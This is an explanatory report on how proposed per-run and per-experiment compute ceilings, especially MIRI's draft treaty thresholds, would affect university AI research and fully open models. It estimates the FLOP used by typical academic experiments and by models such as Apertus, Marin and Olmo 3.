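# How limits on compute per experiment would affect university and open AI research

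## What is a compute ceiling on experiments, and who proposes one?

A compute ceiling is a legal limit on the amount of computation that one experiment or training run may use. In a training run, computers adjust an AI model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it performs its task well. The strongest models need training runs on thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Several groups that want to slow or halt AI development therefore propose limiting computation, because inspectors can measure it and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

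A limit near the scale of the largest commercial models would affect a few companies, while one a thousand times lower would also affect university laboratories and projects that release their models publicly. A detailed proposal in the lower range comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In November 2025, four members of its Technical Governance Team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. The four think that building it with present methods risks human extinction, and they want governments to prevent it, for decades if necessary.

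### Measuring compute

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication or an addition. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of hardware is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s is then like the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times the size of a run of 10^22.

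Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), whose performance is usually compared with that of Nvidia's H100. Scher and colleagues define one "H100-equivalent" as 990 trillion operations per second in half precision (16-bit) format. Universities commonly allocate compute in GPU-hours, meaning one GPU for one hour. An old chip performs far fewer operations in an hour than an H100, so converting GPU-hours to operations requires knowing the chip model. No chip runs at its peak speed throughout a real experiment, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The share of peak speed that an experiment achieves is its utilization, and 40% is a reasonable assumption.

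Two estimates cover most cases. The first works from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

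The other estimate works from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

A server with eight H100s that runs for a week (604,800 seconds) at 40% utilization performs 8 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 604,800, or about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. At that rate, it would need about 22 weeks to train the 7-billion-parameter model. One H100 at the same utilization performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 GPU-hours and 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000.

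Deciding what to include in the total is harder. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that there is no agreed standard, and that published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. They leave out earlier tests and later refinements, though the earlier tests may be most of the work for someone studying methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) therefore added up every model that researchers trained for a given paper, including those they retrained with a component removed to see what it contributed. For the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, his total was 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. This method still misses failed attempts that were never published.

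### Why limit experiments as well as finished models

A model's capability depends on its data and algorithms as well as on compute, and better algorithms produce a stronger model from the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, something that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. A government that restricted only large training runs would have to keep lowering the limit and eventually monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring both impractical and wrong. MIRI's companion essay, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, adds that newer data suggest the compute needed is falling much faster than the estimate.

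Progress also sometimes jumps well above the average rate. By the same estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress in one step, and Scher and colleagues worry that another such invention would arrive with little warning. They also worry about approaches to AI outside deep learning, the current technique of training large neural networks. Such approaches might need far less compute, so a compute ceiling gives little protection against them.

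Limits on compute also matter because researchers need compute to find better methods. They test an idea by training a model with it and seeing whether the model improves. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites reports from practitioners at AI companies that many ideas which do well in small experiments fail at larger scale, and adds that some of the most important inventions show their full benefit only in large training runs. Under a ceiling on experiments, researchers could still think of improvements but couldn't run the large tests that are often needed to show whether they work.

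How much this would slow them is disputed. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute, rather than of ideas or skilled people, holds back research at the leading companies. The MIRI team's agreement restricts some research by subject as well as limiting compute.

### The numbers in MIRI's agreement

The draft contains several limits, which work together.

| What it covers | Level | Consequence |
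|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run below those bans | Above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) | Needs approval in advance; inspectors monitor it |
| Any training run | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Chips in one place or on one fast network | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

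The definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), reinforcement learning (training by reward), and large searches over training settings where the search itself updates parameters. A doctoral student's experiment counts in the same way as a company's product, whatever its purpose and whether or not anyone will use the model. The FLOP limits do not apply to an experiment that only queries a finished model, because it changes no parameters, although the limit on chips might.

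Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP by looking at existing models. This is a little below the training compute of systems near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expected models of that size to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin for improvements in the period before the treaty took effect, which the companion essay estimates at one to two years. MIRI estimates that a run at the Strict Threshold would cost around a million dollars.

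The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training addresses a different problem, the models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not recall those copies, but governments could still try to stop people from making them much more capable. The proposal would therefore allow continued use and modest retraining but ban large modifications.

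The reasons for setting the Monitored Threshold at 10^22 FLOP are more practical. Models trained with that much compute had so far appeared harmless, and a run of that size is demanding enough that hobbyists would not do one by accident. Monitoring larger runs would also let the authorities detect algorithmic progress made despite the restrictions, because if models of a fixed size began to improve, somebody must have found a better method.

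The limit on chips, 16 H100s, follows from the limits on FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unsupervised owner of 16 H100s could reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. They assume 50% utilization and an 8-bit number format in which the chip runs twice as fast. With half precision and 40% utilization, the same cluster needs about 18 days and five years. (Using the 8-bit format doesn't reduce the FLOP counted under the treaty, which uses either the half-precision equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.) Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many, but MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, describes 16 H100s as roughly the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab.

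MIRI's team acknowledges that little supports its exact figures. It wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can have without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk. A limit that is too low would forgo many of AI's benefits, and one that is too high would be very dangerous. On how high is too high, the team writes, "Unfortunately, nobody knows." Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself, either. The team would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but testers can measure those only once the model exists, and by then it may be too late. Companies do have "scaling laws", formulas that predict how a model's error falls as training compute grows. But these hold for fixed algorithms and fixed data, and nobody can confidently translate the predicted error into what a model will be able to do.

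The team therefore calls its own ceiling a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty begins. It defends a low figure by comparing the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake hard. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it gives no reason to choose 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. The specific figure rests on a comparison with existing models that dates from 2025. The draft lets a technical body propose new thresholds, and in an emergency the body's head can change them immediately for thirty days.

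Large runs are much easier to detect than small ones, which is a reason to set higher limits, but Scher and colleagues decided not to give this much weight. They concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find and that the 16-chip rule would be hard to enforce. They nevertheless mention that the treaty's technical body might have to lower the limit to eight chips.

### Limits on runs, on actors and on hardware

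The FLOP limits in MIRI's draft apply to each training run separately, not to a laboratory's total compute. A laboratory with 16 H100s could carry out ten separate runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP in a year without approval, but it would need approval for a single run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which uses the same total.

Barnett describes two other designs. One is a compute budget for each actor, such as a researcher or a company, over a period of time, for example 10^21 FLOP per month. A regulator could enforce it by rationing cloud computing or with on-chip mechanisms that count operations. Under this design, the volume of research an actor does matters a great deal. A laboratory on that budget could not do even one of the runs just mentioned, since each would use nine months' allowance.

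The other design is a hardware cap, which limits the combined speed of the chips that someone may own or use. Barnett's example is 5,000 trillion operations per second, enough for five H100s or sixteen of the older A100 chips. A central registry and checks on the chips' location would enforce it. Researchers could partly get around the cap by running their chips for longer. Five H100s at 40% utilization perform about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in a month and 6 × 10^22 in a year. But the cap would also block some work that a FLOP budget would allow. ZeRO, a technique for spreading the training of one model across many GPUs, took a negligible number of operations to develop by Barnett's count, because its inventors did not need to train whole models to test it. They did need hardware with a speed of about 50,000 trillion operations per second, ten times his example cap.

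MIRI's agreement combines a limit per run with a hardware cap. The cap helps enforce the limit, because inspectors would be very unlikely to notice a forbidden run on chips they did not know about.

A newer idea is to limit the share of a company's compute that can go to making models more capable, rather than set a fixed amount. In July 2026, according to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In response, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers, among other options, a rule on how each leading company divides its compute. The rule might require at least 70% to go to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that the company publishes, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. The amount of compute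 this allows would grow with the company's stock of chips.

The leading written proposals limit training runs. None of them defines forbidden research by the amount of compute an experiment uses, though a ceiling that did so would be a close variant of what they propose. Scher, writing about how to verify a ban on certain AI research, deliberately leaves open which research the ban would cover. One way to define it is with a FLOP threshold, so that any experiment above the threshold would be restricted, whatever its topic. Inspectors could then check a number without having to judge what a project was about, but a model for reading medical scans would face the same limit as a model meant to improve itself.

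The variant also differs from a limit per run because it counts the combined compute of all the runs in an experiment. Suppose a team trains 50 small models of 4 × 10^20 FLOP each to compare two methods. Every run is far below 10^22 FLOP, but the experiment totals 2 × 10^22. A limit per run would generally allow this work, while a limit per experiment would stop it or require the team to ask for permission. MIRI's draft is already slightly closer to a limit per experiment, because it counts a large search over training settings as a training run.

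### Other proposals, and thresholds that do not forbid

MIRI's thresholds are the lowest of the current detailed proposals. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight plans for international agreements on AI and found that four specify thresholds: the MIRI agreement, a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

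| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Runs need a licence or monitoring above | Hardware banned above | Hardware needs a licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
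| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The compute levels at which the two plans ban training differ by a factor of a thousand, as do the levels at which oversight begins. Under Aguirre's plan, a university could train a model with a hundred times the compute of MIRI's Monitored Threshold without a licence.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, proposed similarly low limits. It set a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21 upwards, a tenth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring starts. Between those levels, developers would have had to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Countries would have met at least once a year to review the ban, because dangerous systems were expected to need less compute as methods improved. The ban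 was also wider than MIRI's, since it covered the possession and use of models as well as their development. Read literally, the treaty would have outlawed OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already on the market and had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

A compute ceiling prohibits experiments that use more than a set amount of compute. Most of the compute thresholds that governments have adopted or debated are milder and only give the developers of models above the threshold extra duties, such as reporting to a regulator, testing for dangerous abilities or tracking incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* defends them as a filter for choosing which models to scrutinize more closely, not as a verdict that a model is dangerous. A harmless project wrongly caught by such a threshold has to do some extra paperwork, but a ceiling would end it. MIRI's Monitored Threshold falls between the two because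 it triggers duties but also lets inspectors refuse permission, so for researchers it works as a ban that officials can lift.

The article also argues that thresholds can spare small companies, universities and individual researchers, because training a cutting-edge model costs millions of dollars. That argument works only if the threshold is high. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a run of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's inspectors would step in, would cost about ten thousand dollars.

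## How much compute do academic experiments use?

Few academic experiments use close to 10^22 FLOP, even though many laboratories could afford the ten thousand dollars that much compute would cost. The best available evidence suggests that a typical experiment uses around 3 × 10^20 FLOP. That estimate depends partly on a guess about running time, because researchers usually publish which chips they used but not for how long.

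### The hardware behind language-processing papers

The largest set of measurements comes from natural language processing (NLP), a field that includes the study of language models. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) held between 2020 and 2025 to find out which GPUs each paper's experiments used, and how many.

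There were too many papers to read by hand, so the team used a language model to extract the hardware details. To test its accuracy, one researcher labelled 400 papers and a second independently labelled 120 of them. The two agreed on the GPU model in 91% of the shared papers and on the number of GPUs in 87.5%. The team then compared four language models against these labels and chose DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 0.88 out of 1 for getting both the GPU model and the number right. They removed introductions and reviews of earlier work from the text beforehand so that the language model would not pick up hardware used in other people's experiments.

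Next, they looked up the peak half-precision speed of each GPU and multiplied it by the number of GPUs. Where a paper described several set-ups, they took the largest, because adding them together might have counted the same machines twice.

The result is a speed in FLOP/s, not an amount of compute, so it doesn't show whether four GPUs ran for an afternoon or for two months. Chen and colleagues settled for speed because most papers don't include enough information to work out the amount. Of the 240 papers they checked that mentioned GPUs, only 92 gave any indication of consumption, such as the running time, the number of runs or the number of tokens processed, and these were too varied to convert into a common unit.

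The median speed rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to four Nvidia A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. It rose partly because the A100 replaced the older V100 and partly because researchers used more GPUs at once. The share of papers with one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% to 35.9%, while set-ups with three to eight became more common. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count used nine or more, and papers with more than 32 were rare throughout the period.

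In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the fastest hardware had between 84% and 90% of the total computing speed. Work on AI agents and on models that write code tended to use the most hardware, and work on grammar or sentiment the least.

That same fifth received only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. Its papers were more likely to be among the most-cited tenth (14.5%, against 9.1% of the rest), but most highly cited papers came from outside it. After adjusting for topic, year, conference and team size, Chen and colleagues found that using ten times as much hardware was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentage points higher. Hardware explained less than 0.5% of the variation in rank.

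So a ceiling that stopped only the largest experiments would not have affected most of the influential NLP papers of those years. But many small studies test or adapt models that a company trained at great expense, so the field still relies on large training runs. Citations also measure attention from other researchers, not how much a paper advances what AI can do.

### From speed to FLOP

To turn the median speed into an amount of compute, suppose that a researcher runs the four A100s for a week at 40% utilization:

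1,248 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 33 times below MIRI's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and 3,300 times below its Strict Threshold of 10^24. A 30-day run would use about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, still nearly eight times below the Monitored Threshold. The table applies the same calculation to larger set-ups.

| Hardware, at 40% utilization | One week | 30 days | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP |
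|---|---|---|---|
| Four A100s (the median for 2025) | 3.0 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 232 days |
| The 95th percentile for 2020–2025 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 48 days |
| Eight H100s | 1.9 × 10^21 | 8.2 × 10^21 | 37 days |
| 32 A100s | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 29 days |

The 95th percentile covers all six years, so the figure for 2025 alone is probably higher. Even so, on most of these set-ups, a single run would need MIRI's approval only if it occupied the whole set-up for more than a month.

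Tests on real hardware give similar times. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, timed a few training steps for several well-known models and calculated how long full training would take on machines that universities own. For Pythia-6.9B, an open language model that took roughly 10^22 FLOP to train, they estimated 170 days on four A100s and 32 days on eight H100s. These times are somewhat shorter than the table implies, but they rely on the best software settings found for each machine. With standard settings, training the Pythia models took about four times as long on average, so researchers who don't tune their software may get well under 40% utilization.

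Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, assumed 15% to 35% when it estimated what Chinese AI companies spent on training. With those values, the median week is 1.1 × 10^20 to 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 38 to 88 times below the Monitored Threshold.

A paper usually reports many runs, and a limit on whole experiments would count their combined compute. Passing 10^22 FLOP on four A100s would take 34 week-long runs, or about eight months if they ran one after another. The median project in a survey of AI researchers, described below, took 123 days. Four A100s running continuously for that long would perform about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the threshold.

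However, the margin is shrinking. The median speed grew about fourteenfold in five years, or roughly 70% a year. If that continued, a month-long run on median hardware would reach 10^22 FLOP around 2029, and a week-long run around 2032. This is an extrapolation, and a treaty that restricted chips might slow the growth. But a fixed limit that is comfortable for universities today would become tighter over time, and MIRI's team expects that the limit may need to be lowered as algorithms improve.

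### Foundation-model research

The median was also four GPUs for papers on foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. This figure comes from *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 5,889 papers that eight major AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The mean was 46 GPUs because a few papers used very large numbers of them.

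The figure for project length comes from their survey of 229 researchers about 312 papers. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs, and about half or more used four or fewer. This changed little from year to year, even as the share of foundation model papers at these conferences rose from 2% to 35%.

Hao and colleagues classified 49% of the papers as mainly about inference (running a finished model), 36% as mainly about fine-tuning or otherwise adapting a model, and only 13% as mainly about pre-training (training a model from scratch). The pre-training papers used significantly more GPUs than the others. MIRI's FLOP limits would not affect most of the inference papers, and fine-tuning usually needs far less compute than pre-training.

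### Surveys of what academics can use

The figure of four GPUs also appears in the most often quoted survey on this subject. Khandelwal and colleagues questioned 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some of the better-equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an article on research funding in the United States, still relied on the survey in November 2026.

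The survey describes conditions more than two years ago. It was also small, and the team recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups. About 60% were doctoral students. The survey is useful because it measured access, while the studies of published papers measured reported use, and the two agree closely. The respondents mostly fine-tuned models, ran them or trained small ones. Only 17% said they pre-trained models with fewer than a billion parameters.

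Two-thirds of the academics surveyed rated their satisfaction with their university's computers at three out of five or lower. Most wanted to run experiments that needed more compute. Current use therefore understates how much compute academics would use if they had better equipment.

An earlier, larger survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had more encouraging results. It found that academics spent less money on compute than researchers in industry but reported similar use of hardware. In *Resource Democratization*, the published version of the survey, more than 500 respondents expressed more concern about finding skilled people and data than about compute.

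### Vision, planning and other fields

Evidence from outside language processing is thinner. In 2026 CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, began requiring authors to describe their hardware on a form, but the section on the compute behind their results was optional. As with the NLP papers, this may produce good data on which machines researchers have but poor data on how much they use them.

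*61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, an attendee's account (mlhonk, 2026), reports as the main result a strong correlation between the number of GPUs and paper acceptance. Its explanation is that more GPUs let a team try more experiments, which raises the chance that one works. If so, the advantage comes largely from the number of runs. A limit on combined compute would then reduce the advantage, but a limit per run would not.

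Some individual papers do give their GPU-hours, partly because NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks authors about compute in a checklist. Four recent examples come from different kinds of research:

- *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) involved thousands of very small models trained on exercises such as sorting.
- *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compared 54 model configurations, with one GPU for each run.
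- *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) covered computer vision and planning, using models that predict what will happen in a video.
- *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) concerned models that choose good settings for training other models.

At 40% utilization, an A100 performs about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per hour, roughly a third of what an H100 does. At this rate, the reported hours convert to FLOP as follows.

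| Paper | Reported use | Approximate FLOP | Distance below 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* | 260–415 GPU-hours for 2,160 runs | Under 2 × 10^20 | More than 50 times |
| *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* | 907 A100-hours of training | 4 × 10^20 | 25 times |
| *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* | About 2,000 A100-hours for the project | 9 × 10^20 | 11 times |
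| *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* | 1,872 H100-hours for all models | 2.7 × 10^21 | Nearly 4 times |

(The first row assumes that every GPU was as fast as an A100, which probably overstates the total.)

These totals cover many runs, so the individual runs were smaller. The 54 configurations averaged 17 GPU-hours each, or less than 10^19 FLOP. The 2,160 small models took about 7 to 12 GPU-minutes each. In the video project, only about 300 of the 2,000 hours went to training the predictor and using it to plan. The rest went to probes, which are small classifiers used to test what a trained model has learned, and other tests.

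Four papers can't establish an average, especially since only a minority of researchers disclose this information. But they do show that a project with thousands of runs can stay far below the threshold. A limit on combined compute would come much closer to affecting ordinary work than a limit per run, since the last project would need permission if it were four times as large.

There seems to be no survey of compute use in reinforcement learning and robotics on the scale of the NLP one, and compiling one would be difficult partly because some papers lack exact figures. For example, *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), on agents that keep learning in environments too complex for them to master, reports only that one modern GPU could repeat its experiments in less than a day, because the cluster used kept no record of compute. A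 full day on an H100 would be about 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

### What the published figures leave out

Only 38.5% of the papers that Chen and colleagues examined gave both the GPU model and the number of GPUs, so the median describes that group and might not hold for the others. The researchers found that papers with industry authors or international teams were about as likely as others to give these details. Studies that use a company's model over the internet are mostly missing because they may involve no local GPUs. Including them would probably lower the median, since they often involve no training.

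But papers can understate compute by leaving out failed and preliminary runs. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs in the text with the number the author gave in the survey. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some respondents said they had left out experiments that didn't make the final version, or had described only the set-up they used for most of the work. Running times were even harder to recover from the papers, and the team's software missed 89% of the GPU-hours that authors could supply when asked.

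NeurIPS asks authors to disclose in its checklist whether the whole project took more compute than the published experiments. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) acknowledges that its total excludes additional preliminary experiments. A regulator who relied on published figures would therefore underestimate how much compute a project needs. This matters a great deal for a limit on combined compute but very little for a limit per run, because an abandoned run is seldom larger than the successful one.

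The samples also include papers from companies. Chen and colleagues found that papers with at least one industry author had 85% faster hardware than others on the same topic from the same conference and year. Hao and colleagues, who classified papers by senior author alone, found little difference in the number of GPUs, but industry papers dominated at the highest speeds. A sample of university papers alone would probably have a median below four A100s and lack much of the upper tail.

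Finally, both teams studied mainly papers that leading conferences had accepted. Hao and colleagues found that papers rejected by one of these conferences, ICLR, had used somewhat fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, though the GPU counts of the two groups overlapped heavily. Academic work as a whole may therefore use slightly less compute than these figures suggest.

Most of these errors make the typical academic run look larger than it is. Unreported work is the main exception, but it would have to use many times as much compute as the published work to bring a typical project to 10^22 FLOP.

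### A typical experiment is much smaller than a typical budget

A laboratory's usual experiments are a poor guide to what it can afford. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October prices of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers. At those prices, the run would cost between $19,000 and $25,000.

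This is about twice the $10,000 that MIRI's estimate implies, and most of the difference comes from efficiency. With the 8-bit number format and 50% utilization that MIRI's team assumed for its limit on chips, the run needs 2,800 hours and costs $8,000 to $10,000. With the 15% to 35% utilization that Epoch AI assumed, it would cost $22,000 to $66,000. Prices were still rising in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

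The median week of computing, by comparison, equals about 210 H100-hours and would cost $580 to $750 to rent.

Whether an academic can pay $25,000 depends on the grant. It would take up about 8% of a three-year, $300,000 grant, which is a large but possible purchase. Universities as a whole spend far more. Allen and Taufer calculated that the median research-intensive university spent $6.1 million on computing research in 2024 in US states that traditionally receive less federal research funding, and $14.9 million in the other states. Individual researchers are finding it harder to get some of this money. The National Science Foundation, a major public funder of computer science in the United States, made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%.

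Many laboratories already own enough hardware to exceed the Monitored Threshold. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with four A100s at $85,000 in 2024. Over three years at 40% utilization, it could perform 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, almost five times the threshold. Academics rarely devote a machine to one experiment for that long because they share it. Some of the survey's respondents waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. In addition, 41% said that their university's cluster did not let them spread one job across several machines. These limits and the lack of cloud budgets explain much of why experiments stay small.

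A limit of 10^22 FLOP per run would therefore interrupt very little of what academics do now. It would mainly affect the occasional ambitious run, for which a laboratory saves up money or reserves its best machine for a month or more. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.9 million to $2.5 million at October's prices, so few university groups could attempt one without a large allocation on a national supercomputer.

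## Which open models and public research projects come near the proposed ceilings?

A few public and nonprofit projects do obtain computing time on that scale. By the best available estimates, at least four of their language models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so MIRI's agreement would have banned them. Most of the other well-known models from such projects fall between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's inspectors would have to approve them. None of the projects' models reaches 10^25 FLOP, where oversight begins in the plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre.

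"Open" commonly describes both open-weight and fully open models, which Lambert (2026) distinguishes in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but its developer may reveal little about how it was trained. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so other people can study or repeat the training. Nearly all the projects below are fully open.

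### The largest open language models

The largest by compute is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025 together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The bigger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages. The usual rule gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

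*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports a slightly higher total of 6.74 × 10^24. The rule leaves out some operations, such as those that compare tokens with one another, which probably explains the difference.

The hardware figures are consistent with the compute estimate. Apertus's main run took about 6 million GPU-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer with chips of the same generation as the H100, which implies a utilization of about 32%. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, the same run would cost around $16 million. Apertus used nearly seven times as much compute as the Strict Threshold allows, and more than twice as much as DeepSeek-V3, one of the models Scher and colleagues considered when choosing that threshold.

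Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University in 2024, has passed 10^24 FLOP twice, first with a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) describes that run, which covered about 6.4 trillion tokens. Marin had one full-time employee at the time and trained the model largely on spare chips from Google, according to its co-founder (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). A small organisation can therefore complete a run of this size if someone donates the hardware.

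The project has since joined Open Athena, a nonprofit that wants academics to have access to the most advanced AI, and has grown to ten full-time staff. Its newest model, Marin 535B-A23B, finished pre-training on 5 November 2026 (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. Only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters are active at a time, so training on 18 trillion tokens took about 6 × (23 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A foundation set up by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and his wife Lori donated the compute.

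The fourth model is Olmo 3 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models, reports that pre-training the 32B model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilization on H100s, that is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The run would fall below the Strict Threshold only if utilization were under 27%.

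The table also lists smaller and older models. BigScience, an international collaboration, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, developed Pythia. SmolLM3 comes from a company, Hugging Face, but is also fully open.

| Model | Basis of the estimate | Training FLOP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Developers' own figure | 6.7 × 10^24 | Above 10^24 |
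| Marin 535B-A23B (2026) | 23B active parameters, 18T tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 | Above 10^24 |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 1.05 million GPU-hours | 1.5 × 10^24 | Above 10^24 |
| Marin 32B (2025) | 32B parameters, 6.4T tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | Above 10^24 |
| Apertus 8B (2025) | 8B parameters, 15T tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | Between |
| Marin 8B (2025) | 8B parameters, 12.75T tokens | 6.1 × 10^23 | Between |
| BLOOM (2022) | 176B parameters, 366B tokens | 3.9 × 10^23 | Between |
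| SmolLM3-3B (2025) | 3B parameters, 11T tokens | 2.0 × 10^23 | Between |
| Marin Snowball 67B-A2B (2026) | 2B active parameters, 10T tokens | 1.2 × 10^23 | Between |
| Pythia 12B (2023) | 12B parameters, 300B tokens | 2.2 × 10^22 | Between |
| Pythia 2.8B (2023) | 2.8B parameters, 300B tokens | 5.0 × 10^21 | Below 10^22 |

The list is incomplete. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares its model with K2-V2, another fully open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Training a model of that size passes 10^24 FLOP after 2.4 trillion tokens, far fewer than most developers now use, so K2-V2 is probably above the threshold too.

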